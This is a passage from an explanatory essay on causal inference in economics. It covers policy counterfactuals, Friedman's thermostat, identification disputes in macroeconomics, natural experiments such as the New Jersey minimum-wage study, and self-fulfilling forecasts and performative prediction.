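The economist looks for departures that make the interest rate exactly twice inflation in both quarters. The departures that do this are 0.8 points this quarter and 0.4 points next quarter, and the bank announces both at the start. Inflation this quarter becomes 2.1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.6, and the interest rate becomes 1.5 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 3.2. Next quarter, inflation is 0.8 and the interest rate is 1.6. Under McKay and Wolf's assumptions, this is what the stricter rule would have produced. If the second departure came as a surprise, people would not have allowed for it in the first quarter, and the calculation would be wrong.

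The method has two main limitations. It treats the economy as linear, so a policy change twice as large has twice the effect, and the effect is the same in booms and recessions. It is therefore better suited to comparing ways of responding to ups and downs than to evaluating a permanent change, such as a higher inflation target. It also fails if people learn something from the policy. For example, firms might take a rise in interest rates as a sign that the central bank has seen bad news about inflation, and under a different policy rule they would infer something different from the same rise.

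An exact answer also requires knowing the effects of news about policy in every future quarter, and economists have good estimates for only a few kinds of policy shock. McKay and Wolf used two, one with a fairly brief effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect, and chose the combination that best imitated each new rule. They could approximate several rules well, but not a rule that held the interest rate fixed.

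Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, accept the proof but doubt that economists can obtain the estimates it requires. A model that includes news has more kinds of shock than observed variables, so the data can't separate them all without further assumptions. In one of their examples, an exact answer needed six policy shocks. With only two, the method put the first response of inflation at 0.24 instead of 0.49, and the next at −0.22 instead of 0.23. They also showed that the method can fail badly if monetary policy affects inflation through something other than interest rates, such as business confidence.

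McKay and Wolf partly avoid the shortage of observed variables by using measures of policy shocks that other researchers built from additional data. But Fujiwara and Pagan estimated the effects of one of these shocks in three ways and got quite different responses of inflation. McKay and Wolf's method needs good evidence on policy shocks instead of a complete model of the economy, and that evidence is also scarce.

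### What a machine-learning model would need

A machine-learning model trained on the first period of the consumption example would predict that households spend 9.5 percent of extra income. A more flexible model would predict the same, because the data contain no other response. Such a model could still be very useful to a central bank that planned to keep its current rule. Lucas thought his argument only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts.

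To predict the effects of a new rule directly from data, economists would need to estimate how θ varies with λ, using examples of different policy rules. For this purpose, the sample size is closer to the number of rules than to the number of quarters. Estrella and Fuhrer considered three possible changes in American monetary policy between 1966 and 1997, and found statistical evidence only for the one in 1979. Data from other countries would add more examples, but governments often change several policies at once, and they tend to do so when something has gone wrong.

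Even with several examples, the model might have to extrapolate. Suppose its examples give responses of 0.095 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.345 at ρ = 0.9, and it must predict the response at ρ = 0.99. A straight line through the two points gives 0.40, but the true response is 0.84. The model could get closer if its designers built in the right theory, or if it had examples with ρ near 0.99.

Records of what people expected would help too. Klein wanted economists to use surveys of households and firms instead of assuming how they form expectations. If a survey showed that people expected one tax cut to last a year and another to last ten, a model could use those expectations to explain why they spent more of the second. To predict the effect of a new policy, the model would also have to predict what people would expect once the government announced it.

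A model could instead follow McKay and Wolf's approach and use departures from a single policy rule. It would need records of surprise rate changes and announcements, varied enough in timing to reproduce the path of interest rates under the new rule. Accurate forecasts would help, because the gap between the forecast and actual interest rate is a first estimate of the surprise. But a forecast error need not reflect a departure from the rule, since central banks also react to information that the model lacks.

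## Why do rival causal explanations survive the same data, and how far do natural experiments separate them?

A central bank that responds well to the economy can hide the effects of its interest rate. Economists call this Friedman's thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays at 20°C. Someone who knew nothing about heating and saw only the records would find no link between fuel and indoor temperature, and might conclude that the furnace did nothing.

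### An interest rate that seems to have no effect

Let *y* be output and *r* the interest rate, both measured as departures from normal, with

*y* = −0.5*r* + *u*

where *u* stands for everything else that moves output, such as exports or consumer confidence. Raising the rate by one point therefore lowers output by 0.5 percent. The central bank wants stable output, sees *u* and sets *r* = 2*u*. Output is then −0.5 × 2*u* + *u* = 0. If *u* is 1, the bank raises its rate by 2 points and output stays where it was. If *u* is −3, the bank cuts its rate by 6 points, with the same result. An economist who fits a line to these data finds a slope of zero, however many quarters there are.

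Adding *u* to the regression doesn't help, because *r* is always exactly 2*u*, so the two never move separately. If the bank responds less strongly, the data can be even more misleading. If it sets *r* = *u*, output is 0.5*u*, which equals 0.5*r*, so higher rates seem to raise output.

Durusau (2012), in *…Milton Friedman's thermostat*, reproduces a blog post in which the economist Nick Rowe compares the bank to a driver who holds a steady speed on a hilly road. A passenger sees the gas pedal and the road's gradient change constantly while the speed stays the same. Rowe adds that the driver's mistakes don't solve the problem, because if the bank forecasts *u* (everything else that moves output) as well as anyone could, its errors are unrelated to its rate, and the slope of output against the rate is still zero. The errors would be as good as an experiment if an economist could measure *u*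 accurately afterwards, but nobody has such a measure.

The name comes from *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003), a newspaper article praising the Federal Reserve. While the velocity of money (how often a dollar changes hands) rose from 1988 to 1997, the Fed held money growth to 3.2 percent a year. When velocity fell, money growth rose to 7.5 percent. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout, so anyone who compared only money growth and inflation would have seen money growth more than double with little apparent effect on inflation.

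*Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2018) shows that good policy can even reverse the apparent sign of a relationship. In its model, an extra point of output always adds 0.1275 points to inflation, for given expectations of future inflation. When rising costs push inflation up, the central bank reduces output to contain it. High inflation therefore coincides with low output, and a simple regression on the simulated data gives a slope of −1/6. Economists who concluded that the Phillips curve had disappeared may have been seeing the effects of good policy. In a later version, McLeay and Tenreyro used methods designed to avoid this problem and found a robust Phillips curve in American data.

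### Two models, one set of data

The thermostat is a case of simultaneity, in which two variables affect each other at the same time. The interest rate affects output, and the outlook for output affects the interest rate. Hetzel, writing in the monetarist tradition, describes a similar ambiguity about pessimism. People become pessimistic and try to reduce their debts as growth turns to recession. Keynesian economists often treat this pessimism as a cause of the recession, but it could also be a sensible response to one that began for other reasons.

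The thermostat economy produces the same data as one in which interest rates have no effect, nothing else disturbs output, and the bank moves its rate at random. The two models are observationally equivalent, so another century of quarterly data under the same policy would not separate them. To tell them apart, an economist would need the bank to depart from its rule, or some outside knowledge about why it moves its rate.

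Chatelain and Ralf (2018) argue in *Publish and Perish* that one of the longest disputes in macroeconomics has this form. Some economists assume that people forecast inflation using everything they know, including how policy works, while others assume that people extrapolate from past inflation. Chatelain and Ralf cite a series of proofs that models built on these two assumptions can imply the same data.

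Economists usually separate such models by assuming that some variable affects one side of a market and not the other. Drought reduces the supply of grain but hardly changes how much bread people want. If a drought cuts the harvest by 10 percent and the price rises by 20 percent, people buy about half a percent less for each one percent rise in price. Christiano (2012) explains that economists in the 1970s routinely made such assumptions about large models, and that Sims thought the assumptions "incredible".

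Sims objected in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) that theory supplies very few such assumptions for a whole economy. A household makes its decisions about work, spending and saving together, so whatever affects one decision probably affects the others. Yet model builders put different variables in each equation. One large model treated more than 90 variables, including exports and government spending, as coming from outside the economy, often because explaining them would have taken too much work.

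Expectations make even good assumptions doubtful. Sims pointed out that a frost in Brazil could shift American demand for coffee as well as supply, because Americans who read about the frost might stock up before the price rises. Brazilian weather may therefore be a poor variable for measuring that demand, although it seems ideal because a frost doesn't change anybody's tastes.

Sims didn't want economists to discard the models, because he thought they were useful for forecasting and policy analysis despite these assumptions. His alternative was the vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables. A VAR needs few assumptions to forecast, but it needs further assumptions to identify causes, as Uhlig's ambiguous estimates of the effect of monetary policy on output showed.

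### Romer's attack, and what the models can answer

Thirty-six years later, Romer (2016) argued in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* that the problem was as bad as ever and harder to see. He created artificial data on wages and hours worked from supply and demand curves that he did not reveal. When he used a statistics program to recover the curves from the data alone, it returned an error. When he added the assumption that the supply curve was vertical, the program produced an estimate of demand. When he assumed instead that the supply curve passed through the origin, it produced a different estimate. At least one of the assumptions was false, but the data could not show which.

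The problem grows with the number of variables. In a linear system where each of *m* variables can affect all the others, there are *m*² coefficients to find, but Romer counts only *m* usable equations, one for the average of each variable. He applies this to Smets and Wouters' well-known seven-variable model of the American economy, which has 49 coefficients and 7 equations, so 42 coefficients have to come from somewhere other than the data. If expectations also matter, that shortfall rises to 91.

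In many modern models, the missing information comes from priors, which are probability distributions representing what the researcher believes before seeing the data. Suppose the data show only that two coefficients add up to 1. A researcher who is almost sure that the first is 0.2 will get a confident estimate of 0.8 for the second, while another who is almost sure that the first is 0.7 will get an equally confident 0.3. A reader who looks only at the second coefficient could easily think that the data had determined it. Romer complains that the software no longer returns an error when the data can't determine the coefficients.

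The count of 42 overstates the problem for the actual model because it describes a system with no theory and no lags. Smets and Wouters used a theory with far fewer free coefficients and also drew on how the variables move over time. But Romer objects that the theory itself contains the doubtful assumptions, so this reply only partly answers him.

Romer's argument is weaker when he mocks the finding that monetary policy shocks explain little of the variation in output. In the thermostat economy, such shocks explain none of it, because the bank never departs from its rule. Its interest rate still strongly affects output, which would swing with every change in *u* if the bank stopped responding. Monetary policy can therefore play a large role in a model even when monetary shocks explain little.

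Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt defended the models more broadly in *On DSGE Models* (2018). A central bank has to weigh several effects of a policy against each other, and it needs a model to do this because it can't experiment on a country. Economists can also check parts of a model against other evidence, such as records of how often shops change their prices. These are good reasons to use structural models, but they don't justify trusting a coefficient that comes mostly from a prior.

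### Did bad technology or tight money cause recessions?

In 1982, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott launched real business cycle theory, which attributed most recessions to changes in technology. Technology here broadly means whatever determines how much an economy can produce from given labour and capital. In the basic version of the theory, money affects only prices. New Keynesian economists believed that firms are slow to change prices, and that tighter money therefore reduces sales and employment for a time.

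Real business cycle and New Keynesian models can both explain why output, employment and output per worker tend to fall together in recessions. In a real business cycle model, workers become less productive, so firms hire fewer of them. In a New Keynesian model, sales fall first, and output per worker drops because firms keep some workers who have little to do.

Prescott calculated that technology accounted for 84 percent of the variation in output. But Romer, citing the economist John Cochrane, reports that the estimate had a t-statistic of about 1.2. That implies a standard error of about 70 percentage points, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval covers every possible share from 0 to 100 percent. Other methods gave estimates from zero to about 80 percent.

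The two theories differed more clearly on what would happen if a central bank tightened sharply. Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. Fed officials expected their new procedures to raise interest rates and dampen inflation, and the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) soon rose from about zero to about 5 percent. Two recessions followed. Unemployment rose from 6.3 to 7.8 percent in the first and from 7.2 to 10.8 percent in the second, and inflation fell steeply. Romer considers this the cleanest experiment available, and would rather rely on one such episode than on decades of data in which cause and effect cannot be separated.

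It is strong evidence against the view that monetary policy does nothing to output. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because oil prices roughly doubled in 1979 and 1980, and one episode provides no standard error. Paul Romer was once impressed by the case that higher reserve requirements caused the recession of the late 1930s, but Christina and David Romer (1989) persuaded him that the episode was less clean than it looked.

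A more specific test concerned hours of work. In the basic real business cycle model, better technology makes people work more. But if firms can't cut prices quickly, they sell about as much as before and need fewer hours to produce it. Jordi Galí reported in 1999 that hours fell after improvements in technology, which favoured the New Keynesians. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson then found that hours rose if they used the level of hours per person instead of its growth, so the result depended on a choice most readers would have considered a technicality.

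Real business cycle and New Keynesian economists merged their theories before settling their dispute. Chatelain and Ralf describe a compromise between 1992 and 1997 in which the first group accepted slow-moving prices and the second accepted persistent technology shocks, assumptions each had rejected for more than a decade. They suspect that the job market also played a part, since central banks employ many monetary economists and had little use for a theory in which central banks don't matter. The merged model let economists argue about the size of each shock within one framework, but they still disagree about how much technology contributes to an ordinary recession.

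### Supply or demand in the inflation of 2021–23?

American consumer prices rose by 1.4 percent in the year to January 2021, 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022 and 3.0 percent in the year to June 2023. Economists had been arguing about the cause since before inflation picked up. In February 2021, Larry Summers warned that the government's planned $1.9 trillion of pandemic aid was far larger than the shortfall in demand and might set off inflation. Officials at the Federal Reserve and many other economists expected a brief rise caused by pandemic shortages.

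Summers was right about the surge. In June 2021, the median Fed policymaker projected that inflation in 2022 would be 2.1 percent by the Fed's preferred measure, and it was nearly 6 percent. The Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, stopped calling inflation "transitory" in November 2021. The economist Paul Krugman, who had expected the aid to cause little inflation, published a column in July 2022 titled "I Was Wrong About Inflation".

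In June 2022, Summers, who had blamed excess demand for the inflation, said that containing it would take about five years of unemployment above 5 percent, or a shorter period at a higher rate. Instead, inflation fell by two-thirds over the next year with unemployment below 4 percent. Many economists then moved back towards supply explanations, because inflation caused by shortages should fade as the shortages end. But the fall also fits a demand explanation if inflation responds very strongly to demand when the economy is near full capacity, as Benigno and Eggertsson argued in 2023.

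Mankiw, quoted in *Are AD shocks hard to identify?*, says people want to assign the inflation to supply or demand because the answer might indicate how long it will last and how much the central bank needs to do. The simplest method is to check how prices and quantities move together. Strong demand raises both, while a shortage raises prices and lowers quantities. Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed sorted the categories of consumer spending this way in 2022 and attributed about half of the excess inflation to supply and a third to demand, with the rest ambiguous.

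But strong demand can also cause a shortage. If everyone stuck at home orders furniture and the ports are already full, prices rise and deliveries hardly change. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Bernanke and Blanchard attributed most of the early surge to energy, food and shortages, with tight labour markets becoming more important later. Giannone and Primiceri concluded in 2024 that unexpectedly strong demand was the main cause in both the United States and the euro area. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study treats shortages that strong demand helped create.

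Other countries provide some evidence. Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated in 2022 that American aid might have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. The euro area spent less and still had inflation of 10.6 percent in October 2022, but it had also lost much of its Russian gas. Supply and demand both clearly mattered, but economists still dispute how much each contributed, and there has been only one such pandemic to study.

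### How natural experiments work

Economists who study schools, wages and health often avoid these arguments by looking for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that assigns a treatment almost as if at random. In a 2010 essay, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called the spread of these methods the credibility revolution. Three methods are especially common.

An instrumental variable changes the treatment without affecting the outcome in any other way. During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted young men by a lottery of birth dates. To estimate what military service did to later earnings, an economist

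1. measures how much more often men with unlucky dates served, say 15 percentage points;
2. measures how much less they earned on average, say $450 a year;
3. divides the second number by the first, which gives $3,000 for each man whom the lottery caused to serve.

Using a draft lottery to estimate how military service affected earnings requires assuming that men's birth dates affected their earnings only through service. This assumption would fail if men whose dates made them more likely to be drafted stayed at university to avoid service, because their extra education would also change what they earned.

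Regression discontinuity uses a rule with a sharp cutoff. Israeli schools have traditionally limited classes to 40 pupils, so a year group of 40 can sit in one class while a group of 41 has to split into two. An economist compares test scores just below and just above the cutoff and attributes any jump to class size, assuming that the families on either side are otherwise similar. In Chile, where a similar rule applies at 45 pupils, Urquiola and Verhoogen found that household characteristics also jumped at the cutoff, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of small classes with that of richer parents.

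Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that received a treatment with the change in one that did not. It allows the groups to start at different levels, but assumes that without the treatment both would have changed by the same amount. The best-known example is a study of fast-food restaurants.

### The New Jersey minimum wage

On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. For *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again about eight months after it. They counted a part-time worker as half a full-time one.

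| | Workers per restaurant before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

If employment at New Jersey's restaurants had followed the trend in Pennsylvania, they would have ended up with about 18.3 workers each. They had 21.0 instead, a relative gain of 2.76 workers before rounding, or 13 percent. Simple theory predicts the opposite, since employers should hire fewer workers when wages rise.

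Most of the gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether Pennsylvania shows what would have happened in New Jersey without the new law. Card and Krueger checked this using New Jersey restaurants that already paid at least $5.00, which the law barely affected. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, almost the same as those in Pennsylvania, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to Pennsylvania produced the result.

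The t-statistic was 2.03, which puts the 95 percent interval for the gain at roughly 0.1 to 5.4 workers per restaurant. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the restaurants as independent even though they belonged to just two state economies. If fast-food employment in the two states often drifts apart by a worker or two per restaurant in eight months, surveying a thousand more restaurants would not remove that uncertainty. The study is better evidence against a large loss of jobs than for a gain.

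The survey data were also noisy. In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, Neumark and Wascher used payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same four chains. Changes in employment varied about three times as much in the telephone survey as in the payrolls. They estimated from the payrolls that employment in New Jersey had fallen by 4 to 5 percent relative to Pennsylvania.

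In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) then used official payroll data, which showed that employment grew at a similar or slightly faster rate in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania. They traced the different result in Neumark and Wascher's sample to a few restaurants owned by one franchisee, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records for an earlier study by the Employment Policies Institute. They also studied a 1996 rise in the federal minimum wage that affected Pennsylvania but not New Jersey, and found no relative loss of jobs in Pennsylvania.

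The official data and the reversed experiment together make a fairly strong case that this increase did not destroy many fast-food jobs. Economists still disagree about minimum wages more broadly. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019) studied 138 state increases and found that the number of low-wage jobs barely changed over the following five years. Neumark and Shirley (2022) reviewed the American literature and classified nearly 80 percent of its estimates of employment effects as negative. We can infer little from either finding about an increase far larger than those that states have tried, and New Jersey's 19 percent increase is likewise poor evidence about doubling a minimum wage.

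### Surprises from the central bank

Macroeconomists have looked for natural experiments in the half hour around central bank announcements. They use prices in futures markets to infer what interest rate traders expect from the Federal Reserve. If the expected rate is 4.00 percent ten minutes before the announcement and 4.05 percent twenty minutes after it, the surprise is 0.05 percentage points. This reduces the thermostat problem, because the price before the announcement already reflects what traders knew about the economy. The method assumes that nothing else important happens in those thirty minutes and that traders learn only about the Fed's policy from the announcement.

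The second assumption is doubtful. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) found that professional forecasters tend to raise their growth forecasts after a surprise rate increase, although tighter money should reduce growth. They inferred that people take the increase as a sign that the Fed has seen good news. Bauer and Swanson (2023) proposed instead that the Fed and the forecasters were responding to the same public news, and that traders had underestimated how strongly the Fed would react. Both explanations fit much the same data, so economists faced observational equivalence again when interpreting the surprises they had used to escape it.

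Economists can use surprises to measure how policy affects bond and share prices, which respond within minutes, but surprises are much less informative about output. If a one-point surprise lowers output by 1 percent a year later, a 0.05-point surprise lowers it by 0.05 percent. Other factors move output by perhaps 2 percent over the same year. Detecting the effect would take 7.85 × (2/0.05)², or about 12,600 announcements, by the power formula used earlier for comparing forecasts. The Fed normally makes eight a year. Economists therefore combine the surprises with a VAR, which gives more precise estimates but requires some of the assumptions they had hoped to avoid.

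### What regional comparisons leave out

Regions supply many more observations than countries do. Regional data also reduce the thermostat problem, because a central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country and cannot offset a slump in a single state. Nakamura and Steinsson (2014) studied American military spending. When national military spending rises by 1 percent of national output, military spending in California rises by about 3 percent of the state's output, compared with half a percent in Illinois. A slump in California relative to Illinois doesn't lead Washington to start a military build-up, so the difference in spending between the states works much like an experiment. They found that an extra dollar of spending in a state raised its output by about $1.50 relative to other states.

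A finance minister wants to know how an extra dollar of government spending affects the whole country, and the regional figure does not measure that. In both cases below, the government of a country with two regions spends an extra $10 billion in region A. In the first, higher taxes and interest rates reduce output in region B. In the second, region B gains by selling goods to region A.

| | Change in A | Change in B | Difference between regions | National change |
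|---|---|---|---|---|
| B loses from taxes and interest rates | +$12 billion | −$3 billion | $15 billion | +$9 billion |
| B gains from trade | +$18 billion | +$3 billion | $15 billion | +$21 billion |

The regional multiplier is 1.5 in both cases, but the national multiplier is 0.9 in the first and 2.1 in the second. In a regression across regions, the −3 or +3 is the intercept, the change in a region with no extra spending of its own. The regional comparison cannot show how much of this intercept the spending caused and how much would have happened anyway. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Data from more regions would make the estimate of 1.5 more precise but would not help to choose between 0.9 and 2.1.

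Economists use structural models of taxes, interest rates and trade to infer the national effect from the regional estimate. The regional estimate can still be evidence against some of these models. Nakamura and Steinsson concluded that a multiplier of 1.5 fits much better with models in which extra demand raises output than with models in which prices adjust freely.

### Many teams, one dataset

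Even a good natural experiment leaves the researcher with many choices, and journals tend to prefer significant results. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) examined more than 21,000 tests in 25 leading economics journals, looking for an excess of results just past the significance threshold. The excess was worst in studies using instrumental variables and also noticeable in those using difference-in-differences. Randomised trials and regression discontinuity studies showed less of it, perhaps because they leave fewer choices open.

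Researchers with no preferred answer also disagree. Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2021) had seven economists independently replicate each of two published studies. No two replicators ended up with the same sample size. Their estimates varied by three to four times the typical reported standard error, and in one study they differed in sign.

A larger project led by Huntington-Klein in 2025 showed where some of the variation comes from. In it, 146 teams each estimated three times how an American immigration policy affected employment. With few restrictions, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. Telling every team to use the same research design widened the range to 4.0 points, largely because many did not follow the instructions exactly. When the organisers also supplied data they had cleaned, the range narrowed to 2.4 points. Routine decisions about whom to include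 in the sample therefore mattered a good deal, and published papers often barely mention them.

In finance, Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test the same six hypotheses on the same trading data. The spread between the teams' estimates was about as large as the ordinary standard errors, and it shrank after reviewers commented on the teams' work. One team's standard error can therefore leave out an important part of the uncertainty.

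### Is economics an experimental science?

Angrist and Pischke thought macroeconomists should use natural experiments far more often. They praised Christina and David Romer for reading the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings to find decisions that worked like experiments. They dismissed simulations with structural models as theory, which provides no direct evidence of cause and effect. They also argued that a clear research design makes a study easier to criticise, since readers know which assumption to attack.

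In *But Economics Is Not an Experimental Science*, Sims (2010) replied to Angrist and Pischke that economics cannot be an experimental science. He described natural experiments as "rhetorical devices that are often invoked to avoid having to confront real econometric difficulties". He accepted that they can be useful when researchers apply them well, but thought Angrist and Pischke had claimed too much for them.

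The minimum-wage dispute supports Angrist and Pischke on the value of a clear design. Neumark and Wascher knew which numbers to check, and Card and Krueger could trace the disagreement to a single franchisee. Nobody has been able to check in a similar way Prescott's claim that technology accounts for 84 percent of output variation. Sims has the stronger argument about national policy. Economists have found plausible natural experiments in regional spending, but anyone estimating the national multiplier from them must still decide what happened in region B.

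## What happens when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts?

An economist with a perfect causal model can still publish a forecast that turns out wrong, because people may read it and act on it. *Reflexivity* is the effect of a forecast or theory on the behaviour it describes. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely.

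Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds $20 million in cash and $85 million in loans. If the depositors wait, borrowers repay the loans and everyone gets their money. If a respected analyst predicts that the bank will fail, the depositors may all ask for their money at once. The bank then has to sell its loans quickly, perhaps for half their value, which leaves it with only $62.5 million to pay them. The forecast comes true, although the bank was sound when the analyst made it. A forecast that the bank would survive could also have come true. Pepinsky (2015) argues in *Another Reason why Predicting Financial Crises is Hard* that financial crises are hard to predict partly because they can be self-fulfilling in this way.

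A warning about an epidemic tends to be self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less than predicted, and the forecast looks wrong largely because people heeded it.

### From Morgenstern to Soros

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to travel to Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but if Moriarty expects that, Holmes should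 stay on. Any prediction that Moriarty believes gives Holmes a reason to go elsewhere.

The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using a bank run as an example. He also applied it to racial prejudice. White trade unionists who believed that black workers were strikebreakers kept them out of unions, and some of the excluded workers then took jobs during strikes because they had few other options. The unionists saw this as proof that they were right.

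The investor George Soros applied the idea to financial markets in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He argued that share prices can change the company values they are supposed to reflect, and one of his examples was the conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a conglomerate earns $1 million a year and has a million shares, which trade at $20 because investors expect fast growth. It issues 500,000 new shares to buy a duller company that also earns $1 million but is worth only $10 million. Earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.33, so the investors' expectation of growth seems correct, although neither business has improved.

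### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose inflation will be 3 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, but the government responds to a published forecast *f* by taking measures that lower inflation by half of *f*:

outcome = 3 − 0.5*f*

Suppose inflation will be 3 percent if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by half a point. A forecaster who privately predicts 3 percent is right, but if the forecaster publishes that figure, inflation turns out to be 1.5 percent. Publishing 1.5 percent is also wrong, because inflation is then 2.25 percent. A published forecast of 2 percent comes true, since 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and is called *self-consistent*.

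A forecaster who always publishes the previous outcome would converge on the self-consistent forecast of 2. The forecasts would be 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, with the distance from 2 halving each time. If the outcome reacts more strongly to the forecast *f*, such as 3 − 1.5*f*, the self-consistent forecast is 1.2, but the same method moves away from it. A forecast of 1.3 leads to 1.05, then 1.425, and the distance from 1.2 grows by half each time.

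In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that some forecast will come true even after people react to it, provided the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast. Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead some voters to join the winning side and others to support the underdog. A candidate's vote share must lie between 0 and 100 percent, so it can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. If the vote share also changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal for at least one forecast in that range.

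The proof doesn't show where that point is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that finding it requires knowing the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the inflation example, if the government responds only half as strongly as the forecaster expects, publishing 2 percent leads to inflation of 2.5 percent, whereas the self-consistent forecast would have been 2.4 percent. But Palacio-Vera also models situations such as traffic, in which many people avoid doing what they expect others to do. In that model, if people also learn from their errors, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it.

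Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

There may also be no self-consistent forecast if people react at a threshold. Suppose a government prevents a recession whenever the published probability is 50 percent or more, and a recession happens whenever the government doesn't act. Publishing a forecast below 50 percent makes the true probability 100 percent, and publishing any other forecast makes it 0, so every forecast is wrong. If the forecaster keeps publishing whatever happened last time, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 percent forever.

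Randomising can make such forecasts right on average. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers an event whose probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who chooses at random between 50 percent and a figure just above it will be right on average. But these forecasts are useless, because their mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst any fixed forecast could produce. If the forecaster always said 0, the event would happen only 1 percent of the time and the error would be 0.01.

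### Models that retrain on their own effects

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, founded the field. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, such as squared error. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on those data:

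PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], where *z* comes from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have done better on the data that resulted from deploying it. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are risky and half are safe. If the bank forecast a 50 percent chance of default for everyone, 70 percent of the risky group and 30 percent of the safe group would default. But the bank charges more to borrowers it considers risky, so every 10-point change in a forecast moves the default rate 2 points in the same direction.

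| Model | Forecast for risky group | Actual default rate | Forecast for safe group | Actual default rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, but its error is lower because it makes defaults more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A model's forecast error may therefore fall because the model has changed the world, in this case to the detriment of risky borrowers, and not because it has learned more about the world.

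Retraining always converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how much the data can shift when the model's parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1 in the inflation example, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This is why retraining worked with a reaction of 0.5 and failed with 1.5.

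Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, seven rounds are enough to reduce the distance by 99 percent, but if it is 0.9, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 44 rounds. A forecaster who waits a year for each outcome might therefore need 44 years, even without random noise. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions does not hold. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that even when retraining converges, the stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

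Stronger reactions to a forecast make a stable model much harder to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by even a small margin, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters. A forecaster who publishes only one number could find a self-consistent value by trial and error if the reaction varied continuously with that number and did not change between trials.

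Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this barrier by choosing at random among models deployed earlier. The mixture becomes stable if the training method is *no-regret*, meaning its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They make no assumption about how people respond, so the result covers cases with thresholds, such as when schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. But for general convex losses, the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A school system that makes thousands of predictions may be able to use this method, but an economist who publishes four national forecasts a year would have to wait far longer.

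### Stock-market signals before and after publication

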